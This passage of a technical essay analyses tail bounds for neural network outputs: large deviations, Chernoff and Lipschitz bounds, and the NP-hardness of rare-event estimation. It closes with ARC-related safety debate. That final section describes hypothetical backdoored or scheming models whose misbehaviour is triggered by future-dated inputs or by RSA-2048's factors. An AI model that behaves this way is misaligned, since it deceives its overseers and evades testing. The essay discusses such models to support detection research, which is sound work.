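κ₂ₖ(W) = (2k − 1)(2k − 3)⋯3·1 · κₖ(V).

So it is enough to bound the cumulants of V. This is easy with one hidden ReLU layer, because V is then an average of n independent terms with exponential tails, and its k-th cumulant is at most k!·Cᵏ/n^(k−1). Multiplying by 1·3·…·(2k−1) turns the k! into (2k)!/2ᵏ, which is the growth the method allows.

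The basic method fails for networks with two or more hidden ReLU layers, whatever constants are chosen. It requires cumulants that grow no faster than k!·Cᵏ, which would make E e^(sW) finite for some s > 0. But the tail exponent after two hidden layers is 2/3, so this expectation is infinite for every s > 0. The cumulants must therefore eventually exceed this bound, even though the low-order ones are small. Deep networks with bounded activation functions don't have this obstacle, and only the constants are missing.

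### Wasserstein bounds for every p

The theorem of Fang and Koike offers another route, if the p-Wasserstein distance grows slowly enough with p.

Multiplying the Gaussian tail by exp(5x⁴/(8n)) has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold x by 5x³/(8n). The best pairing of W and Z therefore has a gap of about 5|Z|³/(8n), so the p-Wasserstein distance should grow like p^(3/2)/n. If someone proved this growth rate for p up to about √n, Fang and Koike's theorem would give a range of n^(1/4), the same as the direct calculation.

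Trevisan (2023) proves in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights Are Very Close to Gaussian* that, for any Lipschitz activation function and any finite set of inputs, the p-Wasserstein distance between the network's outputs and their Gaussian limit is at most a constant times 1/n for every p ≥ 1. This requires the limiting covariance matrices to be invertible; otherwise the rate is 1/√n. The constant depends on p, and Trevisan does not work out how, though he suggests that doing so seems possible. If it grew like p², the Gaussian tail would still hold out to n^(1/5). If it grew like p^(5/2), the tail would hold out to n^(1/6), which is no better than the general theorem for sums.

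Tracking the constant through this proof would take some work. One step compares a standard Gaussian with a mixture of two Gaussians whose standard deviations are larger and smaller by a fraction a. This step requires (1 + a)² ≤ √(p/(p − 1)), so for large p, a can be at most about 1/(4p). At width 10,000 and x = 6, Fang and Koike's argument requires p ≈ 27, so a must stay below about 0.009. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer at that width, √V typically fluctuates by 0.011, which is above this limit.

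A bound for a single small p is much weaker. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1/n = 0.0001 at width n = 10,000, Markov's inequality limits P(W > 6) to about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is 59 times the Gaussian tail, and doesn't rule out a probability of zero.

Bounds with explicit constants exist only for small p. Celli gives one for p = 1 and general weights, and Giovagnini and colleagues give one for p = 2. Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, address the harder problem of comparing the whole random function on a sphere of inputs with a Gaussian process, for networks with one hidden layer. Their ReLU bound is also for p = 2, but it shrinks only about as fast as 1/log n, which is too slow to be useful for rare events at any realistic width.

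### A direct bound for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks without biases, one can bound the average over V directly, without using either route. This bound also comes from a calculation rather than a published theorem, but the calculation is a proof and holds at every width and depth.

The logarithm of P(Z > x/√v) is a concave function of ln v, so it lies below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at v = 1 gives

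P(Z > x/√V) ≤ P(Z > x) · Vᵖ, with p = xφ(x)/(2P(Z > x)).

Averaging over V gives

P(W > x)/P(Z > x) ≤ E[Vᵖ].

The power p is slightly more than x²/2, about 18.5 at x = 6. Powers of V have finite averages at every depth, even when E e^(sW) is infinite, so heavy far tails are not a problem here.

The average E[Vᵖ] is also easy to compute. For one hidden layer, let K be the number of units with a positive input, which is distributed like the number of heads in n fair coin flips. Given K, V is 2/n times a sum of K squared standard normals, and the p-th moment of such a sum has a standard formula. Averaging over K gives the single-layer moment. With l hidden layers, V is a product of l independent copies of the single-layer variable, so E[Vᵖ] is the single-layer moment raised to the power l.

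Moving the tangent point away from v = 1 tightens the bound. With the best tangent point for each threshold, the results at width 256 are:

| Threshold x | One layer, numerical ratio | One layer, proved upper bound | Four layers, numerical ratio | Four layers, proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 3.2 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 230 | 300 |

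A different tangent line gives a lower bound. For x above √3, P(Z > x/√v) as a function of v itself lies above its tangent line at v = 1 until v is very large, about 27 million when x = 6. Since V has mean 1, the average of the tangent line is exactly P(Z > x). The true tail can therefore fall below the Gaussian tail only by an amount that is negligible at these widths, because V is almost never that large.

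At width 10,000, the true probability of an output beyond 6 standard deviations is between 1 and 1.084 times the Gaussian tail for a network with one hidden layer, and between 1 and 1.38 times for a network with four. For the one-layer network, the Berry–Esseen bound allows anything from zero to 13 million times the Gaussian tail.

The proof uses Gaussian weights in the last layer and the exact distribution of V. For one hidden layer with another activation function, V is still an average of independent terms, and one can bound its moments in the same way. For deeper networks with biases or other activation functions, there is no exact formula for the distribution of V. The proof would then need explicit bounds on moments of V up to order about x²/2, so the missing constants matter there too. The bound holds only for random weights, so it doesn't show how often any one network gives an extreme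 score across its inputs.

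## Large deviations and one-sided bounds: controlling the exponent of a small probability

Large deviation theory gives the leading exponent of a small probability. For networks with random Gaussian weights, it covers much rarer events than the theorems about the ratio of the probability to the Gaussian tail. But two probabilities with nearly the same exponent can differ by an enormous factor, and the theory describes only the limit of infinite width. One-sided bounds hold at every width, and one applies to a particular trained network. That bound depends on how steeply the network's output can change. The usual upper bound on this steepness makes the probability bound far too weak to certify rare outputs.

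### What a large deviation principle states

A large deviation principle concerns events that become exponentially rare as the width n grows. For a standardised output W, a typical event is W > z√n with z fixed. At width 256, z = 0.5 means a threshold of 8 standard deviations, and at width 10,000 it means 50. The principle gives a function I, called the rate function, such that

(1/n) ln P(W > z√n) → −I(z) as n → ∞.

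Informally, the probability is about e^(−nI(z)). The full definition covers any set of values of W/√n, with an upper bound for closed sets and a lower bound for open ones. In both bounds, the exponent is n times the smallest value of I in the set, so it depends only on the most likely way for the event to happen.

Dividing the logarithm by n removes a lot of information. If we multiply the probability by e^(√n), the left side changes by only 1/√n, which tends to zero, so the rate function stays the same. At width 256 this factor is about 9 million, and at width 10,000 it is about 3 × 10⁴³. The principle also gives no error bound at any finite width, so we cannot use it alone to certify anything about a real network.

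### Results for networks with Gaussian weights

Macci and colleagues proved the first large deviation principles for the outputs of deep networks with Gaussian weights. Their main theorem covers any fixed depth and any finite set of inputs, but requires a continuous and bounded activation function such as tanh. They also cover ReLU, but only for a single input. The layers may have different widths, and n is then the width of the narrowest. A layer that becomes infinitely wider than the narrowest contributes nothing to the rate function, because its average over units is effectively constant.

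*Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU Activation* (Vogel, 2024) extends the principle to ReLU networks with several inputs, and to other activations that grow at most linearly. Linear growth is the critical case. The variance of a layer's outputs depends on an average of σ(z)² over the layer below, and for ReLU, σ(z)² has tails like those of N², where N is a standard Gaussian. The expectation of e^(ηN²) is finite only for η below 1/2. The corresponding expectation is finite for every η if σ grows more slowly, which makes the proof easier, but infinite for every positive η if σ grows faster, and then the probabilities no longer decay exponentially in n.

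In *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026) treat the whole random function on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for every Lipschitz activation function. They also repair a step in Vogel's proof that can fail, for example when the activation is a ReLU shifted by a constant.

In ReLU networks without biases, all inputs of the same length have the same one-input rate function. The functional version therefore implies that the probability that at least one input on a sphere scores above z√n has the same leading exponent as the probability for a single input chosen in advance. The first event may happen in many more ways, but for a fixed input dimension, this multiplies the probability by a factor too small to change the exponent.

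In *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026) prove the first large deviation principle for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The number of channels, which is the number of features computed at each position, plays the role of width. Their theorem covers the random covariances between outputs at different positions and inputs, and it implies a large deviation principle for the outputs themselves.

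Bassetti and colleagues also condition the random weights on a finite training set, as in Bayesian statistics, and find that the rate function for the covariances does not change. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each covariance by a factor that depends on the data but not on the number of channels, so its effect on the rate function vanishes as the number of channels grows. They interpret this as a sign that the network is "lazy", meaning that the data hardly change its internal covariances. But the data could make a rare covariance a million times more likely without changing the rate function.

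Gradient descent, the usual training method, is much harder to analyse. In *Large Deviations of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Hirsch and Willhalm (2024) prove a large deviation principle for how the whole collection of weights evolves as the width and the number of training steps grow together, assuming one hidden layer and a bounded activation function. Computing an exponent requires a minimisation that they say has no closed-form solution, and they call an extension to several hidden layers "still very far-fetched".

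### A large variance or a large final draw

For one input, the rate function has a simple interpretation. Recall that W = √V · Z, where V is the random variance set by the last hidden layer. The output can exceed z√n because V is unusually large, because Z is unusually large, or through some combination of the two. The rate function finds the least unlikely combination:

I(z) = min over v of [z²/(2v) + J(v)].

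The first term is the cost of the final draw. If V = v, then Z must exceed z√(n/v), which has a probability of about exp(−nz²/(2v)). The second is the cost of the variance, since V is near v with a probability of about e^(−nJ(v)). For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, V is an average of n independent terms, and by Cramér's theorem

J(v) = max over η of [ηv − ln(½ + ½(1 − 4η)^(−1/2))].

V is zero exactly when all n hidden units are inactive. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which agrees with the formula's value J(0) = ln 2.

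With several hidden ReLU layers, each layer multiplies the variance by a random factor, and each factor adds a term to the exponent of the small probability. The most likely combination that produces a rare output raises the variance by the same factor in every layer.

### Eight standard deviations at width 256

The Gaussian approximation keeps V at 1, so at width 256 a threshold of 8 standard deviations gives an exponent of 8²/2 = 32. Raising V to 1.42 adds 3.7 to the exponent, but Z then only has to exceed 6.7, which reduces the final draw's contribution from 32 to 22.5. The total is 26.2, the minimum over V.

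The table below repeats the calculation at other thresholds. The last column uses the Lugannani–Rice formula, a saddlepoint approximation that also estimates the factor in front of the exponential.

| Threshold x | Gaussian exponent x²/2 | Exponent nI | Value of V | Final draw | True tail divided by Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.14 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 18 | 15.8 | 1.27 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
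| 8 | 32 | 26.2 | 1.42 | 6.7 | 300 |
| 10 | 50 | 38.1 | 1.59 | 7.9 | 120,000 |

At 8 standard deviations, the two exponents differ by 18%, but the estimated tail probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ is about 300 times the Gaussian one of 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate should be reliable, because at 4 and 6 standard deviations the same formula reproduces the ratios found earlier by averaging numerically over V.

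An error in the exponent is harder to judge than an ordinary relative error because its effect depends on the size of the exponent. An 18% error changes the probability by a factor of 1.7 when the exponent is 3, and by a factor of 66 million when it is 100.

Depth increases the gap between the exponents. With four hidden ReLU layers of width 256, the most likely way to reach 8 standard deviations is for each layer to raise the variance by 25%, so that V is about 2.4 and Z has to exceed 5.1. The exponent is then 18.7, compared with 32 for the Gaussian, so the exponential part of the probability is about 600,000 times the Gaussian one.

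### Moderate deviation principles and Cramér-type theorems

A moderate deviation principle is easily confused with a Cramér-type moderate deviation theorem. The principle gives only the exponent of the probability, as a large deviation principle does, but at lower thresholds. The theorem controls the ratio of the probability to the Gaussian tail. *Cramer's moderate deviations of modularity in network* (2024), a statistics paper about communities in graphs, cites an earlier moderate deviation principle for modularity and then proves the Cramér-type result as a separate theorem.

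Macci and colleagues prove a moderate deviation principle for the same networks as their large deviation principle. If x tends to infinity more slowly than √n, then

ln P(W > x) / (−x²/2) → 1.

The exponent is therefore the Gaussian one over this whole range. The probability that V differs from 1 by any fixed amount is exponentially small in n, and x²/2 is much smaller than n, so the most likely way to exceed x is for Z to be large while V stays close to 1.

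But V doesn't have to stay exactly at 1, and small changes in it affect the ratio. For one hidden ReLU layer of width one million and a threshold of x = 100, the Gaussian exponent is 5,000 and the true one is about 4,940. The exponents differ by only 1.2%, but the true tail is about 10²⁶ times the Gaussian tail. If x grows like n^(1/3), the ratio of the exponents tends to 1 while the ratio of the probabilities tends to infinity.

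The ratio of the probabilities stays close to 1 only while x is much smaller than n^(1/4). At this width, n^(1/4) is about 32, while √n is 1,000. Within the shorter range, controlling the ratio also controls the exponent, but controlling the exponent does not control the ratio. A "moderate deviation principle up to √n" for a network therefore does not imply that the Gaussian tail is accurate that far out.

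### Chernoff bounds

To certify that a harmful output is rare, we only need an upper bound on its probability. The upper half of a large deviation principle often comes from an inequality that holds at every width, called a Chernoff bound. For any s > 0, the event W > x is the same as e^(sW) > e^(sx), so Markov's inequality gives

P(W > x) ≤ e^(−sx) · E e^(sW).

We can then choose the s that makes the right side smallest. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the resulting bound for averages of independent variables and calls the optimised exponent the Cramér transform.

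For one hidden ReLU layer, this exponent is exactly nI(x/√n). At width 256 and x = 8, the best choice is s ≈ 5.62. The first factor is then e^(−45.0) and the second is e^(18.8), so the probability is at most 4.3 × 10⁻¹². This bound is about 23 times the estimated true value, but it is proved without taking a limit. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives an upper bound of 0.08 for the same network. With the Chernoff bound, a threshold of 7 standard deviations is enough to guarantee a probability below one in a billion.

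With two or more hidden ReLU layers, E e^(sW) is infinite, so this bound fails. The earlier bound based on powers of V still works, but both bounds average over random weights.

### Lipschitz constants and random inputs

A different one-sided bound works for a fixed network with random inputs. Suppose that a network's score f has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that moving the input by a distance r never changes the score by more than Kr. Let the input u be a vector of independent standard normals, and let m be the mean of f(u). A classical inequality, known as Gaussian concentration, then gives

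P(f(u) > m + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2K²)).

The key step in the proof is to show that the average of e^(s(f(u) − m)) is at most e^(s²K²/2) for every s. A Chernoff bound with s = t/K² then shows that the probability of f(u) − m ≥ t is at most e^(−t²/(2K²)) for t > 0. The number of inputs, the width and the depth affect this bound only through K. The bound holds however the weights were chosen, so it applies to trained networks too.

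The Lipschitz constant K is also sensitive to changes that barely affect the Kolmogorov distance. For example, adding the earlier hidden unit, 1000 · ReLU(u₁ − 6), raises K to roughly 1,000. If the original network had K = 1.2, the bound at t = 6 rises from 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.99998, which is too weak to be useful.

For most networks, the bound is loose even when we know K exactly. Let s now be the standard deviation of the score over inputs. At x standard deviations above the mean, the exponent in the bound is

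(x²/2) · (s/K)².

The constant K depends on the steepest point anywhere in the input space, while s depends on typical inputs. s is never larger than K, and the two are equal only when the score is a linear function of the input. If K is three times s, the exponent is one ninth of the Gaussian exponent.

*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) shows that the true Lipschitz constant K can be reasonably small in shallow networks. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights, K is of the same order as the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the width. The standard deviation s is also of that order, so K/s does not grow with width. For deeper networks, the paper's upper bound on K grows exponentially with depth but its lower bound does not, so the bounds do not determine how fast K grows.

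### The product of layer norms

Computing K exactly for a particular network is NP-hard, so in practice people use an upper bound. The simplest is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives this bound from the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Activation functions don't increase the product if their slopes are at most 1 in absolute value, as with ReLU. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warn that it can be far too large.

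The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the output of the layer before it, which almost never happens. The next table shows the effect for random ReLU networks with 256 inputs, using large-width approximations for the spectral norms. The second row replaces K with the slope at a typical input, about 16, which the true K must exceed.

| Network and value used for K | K/s | Bound at 6 standard deviations | Threshold needed to certify one in a billion |
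|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, exact K | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 |
| One hidden layer of 256 units, typical slope | 1.2 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 |
| One hidden layer of 256 units, product of norms | 3.4 | 0.22 | 22 |
| One hidden layer of 10,000 units, product of norms | 12 | 0.89 | 80 |
| Four hidden layers of 256 units, product of norms | at least 64 | at least 0.996 | over 400 |

With one hidden layer of 256 units, the product of norms is 45. This bounds the probability by 22%, which gives about as much assurance as 14 samples in which the rare event never occurs. Widening the layer loosens the bound, because the product grows like the square root of the width while the true constant does not. With four hidden layers, the bound is so close to 1 that it is useless at any practical threshold.

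In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) measured the gap in trained networks. They trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a square and computed its slope at a million points spread over the square. The largest slope was about 144, while the product of norms was 389. Because K is squared in the exponent, using 389 instead of 144 divides the exponent by 7.3. For Gaussian inputs, if K = 144 gave a bound of one in a billion, K = 389 would give a bound of about 6%.

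The gap is far larger in deep networks. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product exceeded the largest slope they measured by about 40 orders of magnitude. Using the product instead of that slope would shrink the exponent by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

They argue that the largest measured slope is much closer to the truth than the product is. In ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, they found that mixing the training images with the steepest slopes raised the slopes by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but a measured slope is only a lower bound on K, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The extra unit with slope 1,000 is active on only about one input in a billion, so measuring slopes at a few million random inputs would almost certainly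 miss that unit.

There are better upper bounds than the product, which uses only the fact that an activation function's slope is at most 1 in size. A method called LipSDP also uses the fact that the slope is never negative. It gives the tightest bounds known to be computable in polynomial time, but it requires solving a large optimisation problem and scales badly to big networks. Syed and Hu develop explicit formulas that fall between the two methods in accuracy and in the computation they require. Even a perfect method would leave the loss that comes from using K in place of s.

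Standard transformers have no finite K. Khromov and Singh note that attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the slope has no upper limit over the whole input space. The inequality also assumes Gaussian inputs, and text is not Gaussian. If a generator network turns Gaussian noise into realistic inputs, one can apply the inequality to the generator and the model together, but K must then bound the slope of the combined network.

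## Why these theorems do not carry over to a particular trained network

The theorems about random weights describe an average over many networks, while a safety question concerns one network and the inputs it receives. The average limits how many random networks can be much worse than average, but training can move the weights too far for this limit to help. Other theorems fix the hidden layers and let the inputs vary. Some of these bound the ratio of the output's tail probability to the Gaussian tail, but only for most choices of the output weights, and training produces unusual ones. Also, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate the probability of rare outputs to within a finite factor for every network. Researchers disagree about how much it could help to use information from the training process.

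### From an average to one network

If a ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases, and its inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere, then every input has the same probability q, over random weights, of producing a score above the threshold. Averaging over weights and inputs in either order gives the same result, so q is also the average, over random networks, of the fraction of inputs on which a network's score exceeds the threshold. By Markov's inequality, at most one network in K exceeds the threshold on more than a fraction Kq of its inputs.

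At width 256 and a threshold of six random-weight standard deviations, the direct bound for ReLU networks gives q ≤ 9 × 10⁻⁹. At least 999 random networks in 1,000 therefore exceed the threshold on fewer than 1 input in 110,000. This guarantee applies to networks with fixed weights, but it is 1,000 times weaker than the bound on the average, and it doesn't show which networks are the exceptions.

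Training can easily produce an exception. With 256 inputs, the first layer has 65,536 weights. Suppose training shifts each weight by a tenth of its initial standard deviation, in a pattern that depends only on the training data. Together, the shifts total 25.6 standard deviations in one direction, and a random draw gets that far with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁴. Markov's inequality cannot limit the exceptions to less than about one network in 110 million, because Kq reaches 1 there. Since 10⁻¹⁴⁴ is far smaller, every network trained this way could be an exception without contradicting the average. If the total shift were only two standard deviations, a random draw would get that far 2% of the time, and the average would still be somewhat informative.

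### Hidden units that share an input

A theorem could instead start from one fixed network. Let h(u) be the vector of the n activations in the last hidden layer on input u, scaled so that its squared length |h|² averages n. The score is a·h(u), where a is the vector of output weights, scaled to length 1. This is a sum of n terms, but they all depend on the same input u, so Cramér's theorem doesn't apply. For example, if u is a single number, that number determines all n activations.

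The classical way around this is to consider most choices of a instead of all of them. V. N. Sudakov proved the basic theorem in 1978, and *Berry-Esseen Bounds for typical weighted sums* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2017) restates it. If h does not vary too much in any one direction, the distribution of the score over inputs is, for most a, close to its average over all a. That average is the distribution of r·Z, where r² = |h|²/n and Z is very nearly a standard normal. The product r·Z has the same form as the earlier W = √V · Z, except that V now varies between inputs to one network. Its distribution is close to Gaussian when |h| is nearly the same on almost all inputs.

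Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. They were studying how statisticians explore data. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) adds error bounds for a fixed, finite data set.

Bobkov and colleagues show that the Kolmogorov distance from the Gaussian, averaged over a, is at most a constant times 1/√n. They assume bounds on the third moment of the score in every direction and on the fluctuations of |h|². This is a Berry–Esseen bound for dependent terms, and its error is additive.

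One of their examples has very different tails from the Gaussian. The terms are √2·cos(kω) and √2·sin(kω) for k from 1 to n/2, so one random angle ω determines all of them. For most coefficients the weighted sum is nearly Gaussian, with an error of order (log n)/√n or less. But take a threshold of 6 with n = 10,000. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a random curve crosses a given level, implies that only about one choice of coefficients in 23,000 gives a sum that exceeds 6 at some angle. For all the others, the tail probability is exactly zero. The exceptions exceed 6 with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the average over all choices is still roughly the Gaussian tail.

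### Tail ratios for most output weights

With stronger assumptions, most choices of a also have nearly Gaussian tail ratios. Sodin, in *Tail-sensitive Gaussian asymptotics for marginals of concentrated measures in high dimension*, assumes that:

- |h|/√n is close to 1, with exponentially rare exceptions;
- h and −h have the same distribution;
- for every a of length 1, the probability that a·h exceeds s is at most Ce^(−cs), with the same constants at every n.

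Under these conditions, for most a, the Gaussian tail has small relative error at all thresholds up to n^(1/6), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The trigonometric example violates the last condition. If the coefficients are proportional to the values of the terms at one angle, the sum exceeds √n/2 with probability about 1.2/n, which is far too large for an exponential tail when n is large.

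The proof first uses Markov's inequality to show that a noticeable share of directions a have tails not much above the average tail, which is nearly Gaussian. The exponential tails ensure that neighbouring directions have similar tail probabilities. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any set of noticeable size, so almost all directions satisfy a similar bound.

Eldan and Klartag (2007), in *Pointwise Estimates for Marginals of Convex Bodies*, bound the ratio of the densities for several outputs at once. They assume that the components of h are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that h is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex body. Their bound holds over a range that is a small power of n. The exponents in their proof are at most 1/40, and n^(1/40) is 1.26 at n = 10,000.

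For log-concave vectors, recent papers have made progress on the condition that |h| is nearly constant. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (Klartag and Lehec, 2025) proves the long-standing conjecture that such a vector almost always lies in a thin spherical shell, and *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality* (2026) proves a sharp version by another method.

Hidden activations are rarely log-concave, however. A ReLU unit with zero-mean Gaussian input is exactly zero half the time and spread over positive values otherwise, and no log-concave distribution combines a point mass with a continuous part in this way. Since linear maps preserve log-concavity, a layer containing such a unit can't be log-concave either.

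Sodin's assumptions are easier to meet. One hidden layer of tanh units with random weights and no biases meets them when the inputs are Gaussian and their dimension is comparable to the width. Both |h| and a·h are Lipschitz functions of the input, with a constant that doesn't grow with the width, so Gaussian concentration gives the conditions on length and tails. Flipping the sign of u flips the sign of h, so the symmetry condition holds too. Sodin's theorem therefore gives a relative-error bound for one fixed hidden layer, random inputs and most choices of output weights. A ReLU layer fails the symmetry condition, even after we subtract each unit's mean.

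The theorem doesn't give its constants, and the required widths are enormous even under generous assumptions. If the constant in the range is 1, keeping the relative error to at most 10% at 6 standard deviations, for 99% of output weights, requires about 15 billion hidden units.

### Whether trained weights are typical

In these theorems, "most" refers to directions drawn uniformly at random, but gradient descent sets the output weights based on the activations. If the tanh network starts with all output weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the squared error for a single training example u₀, the new output weights are proportional to h(u₀). After we rescale them to length 1, the score on u₀ is |h(u₀)|, or about √n. At width 10,000 that is about 100, while typical random output weights give a score of order 1 on the same input.

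Weights that are typical for the central limit theorem can still give atypical tail probabilities. Gantert, Kim and Ramanan (2015), in *Cramér's theorem is atypical*, study weighted sums of independent terms with sufficiently light tails. They prove that the sums have the same large deviation rate function for almost every sequence of weight directions. For many symmetric distributions, equal weights give a different rate function.

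With 10,000 random signs and a threshold of 20 standard deviations, the ratio of the sum's tail probability to the Gaussian tail probability falls from the earlier 0.26 for equal weights to about 0.02 for typical random weights. The largest possible sum also falls, from 100 standard deviations to about 80. Both sums are close to Gaussian near the centre, so checking the centre would not show which tail applies.

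There is also some direct evidence from small trained transformers. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes fitting Gaussians to their logits. The Gaussians didn't fit the tails well, so the researchers moved to a method that relies less on the Gaussian shape.

### A logical formula inside a network

Unless P = NP, no theorem of this kind could lead to an efficient and accurate method for every network, because a network can encode 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to m variables satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true".

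To encode a formula, let the inputs be m random bits, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and use one hidden unit per clause. For the clause above, the unit is

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

Each clause's hidden unit equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 minus the sum of the hidden units, so it is 1 if the assignment satisfies every clause and zero or less otherwise. The probability of a positive score is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ.

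For a formula with 100 variables, this probability is zero if no assignment satisfies it and at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, if one does. An estimate within any finite factor of the truth must be zero in the first case and positive in the second. So even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a billion would be enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

Additive accuracy is much easier to achieve. About 18,000 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the formula and however many variables it has. In both cases the estimate would be zero, which is correct to within 0.01.

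Deciding whether a tail probability is zero is also coNP-hard when the inputs are Gaussian instead of bits. (A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.) *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the score stays at or below a threshold on any input set that contains an open set. ReLU networks are continuous, so a score that exceeds the threshold at one point also exceeds it in a small region around that point, which has positive probability under Gaussian inputs. The tail probability is therefore zero only if the score never exceeds the threshold.

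The problem is no easier for narrow networks if they can be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes 3-SAT in ReLU networks only four units wide, with a single input between 0 and 1. The output reaches zero for some input if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1/2 for every input if it isn't.

Counting a network's unsafe inputs exactly is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The proof matches each satisfying assignment with exactly one unsafe input. The paper also gives a randomized method that uses a verification program to compute a lower bound on the fraction of unsafe inputs at a chosen confidence level. Such a bound can show that a network fails too often, but certifying that failures are rare requires an upper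 bound.

### What the hardness results leave open

The satisfiability argument shows that no method can be efficient, accurate to within a finite factor and valid for every network, unless P = NP (or, for randomized methods, unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem). A method that lacks one of these properties may still exist. The Lipschitz bound, for example, is always valid but often far too large.

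Some networks are easy to analyze. If every activation function is the identity, verification reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. With Gaussian inputs, the score of such a network is exactly Gaussian. A ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 256 units is linear on each of at most 32,897 regions, so a computer can check them all. But the number of regions grows roughly as the width raised to the power of the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that little improvement over checking every region is possible in general. Under a standard complexity assumption, any algorithm that approximates the maximum of a shallow ReLU network within any factor needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

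A hard worst case also doesn't imply that random networks are hard. But adding some randomness to a hard network is not enough to make it easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, and proves that an efficient algorithm for exactly verifying the resulting networks would still give efficient randomized algorithms for all of NP. The proof starts from networks designed to be hard, so it doesn't settle the case of fully random weights.

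Extra information can help too. Someone who knows a satisfying assignment can quickly prove that the probability is at least 2⁻ᵐ. Proving that it is zero requires ruling out every assignment, and no known method always gives a short proof of that. Hilton makes a similar point about backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An estimator may not be able to find a backdoor efficiently but may still be able to estimate its effect once someone points it out.

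### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that such estimates can become useful for safety. His first objection in *Low Probability Estimation* concerns the input distribution. In his example, a model behaves catastrophically only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. As in ARC's earlier example of 20 features, the result depends on whether the properties are independent. The probability of catastrophic behavior is 8 × 10⁻¹² if they are, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ if they always occur together. The correlation depends on what people write, so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

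According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that an estimator only has to know as much about such correlations as the model does. He finds this reasonable but says it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually doesn't know how often something will trigger it. He also says he never understood the phrase "what the model knows". If it means the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own trigger, the task is to extract a belief the model is hiding, and he doesn't see how tracking distributions through the network would help.

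The estimates could also be used in training. An adversary would propose input distributions with a high estimated probability of catastrophe, and training would lower that probability. Matolcsi thinks this is more promising, but he doubts that anyone could describe a realistic distribution that triggers misbehaviour without being able to give one specific input that does. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that are hard to fake. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032, testers could write news articles from that year with many possible names for the president, in the hope that some combination of details triggers the misbehaviour.

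Training against an estimated probability of bad behavior doesn't work when the trigger is cryptographic. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. A random 1,024-bit guess at a factor has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being right. Even a perfect estimate of the probability would be so small that training against it would have no noticeable effect.

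A possible solution is to define the distribution by a condition, such as "two numbers whose product is RSA-2048", even if no one can sample from it. The probability of catastrophe under that distribution would be 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the method will need such distributions but gives no algorithm for handling them. The testers would also have to think of the right condition.

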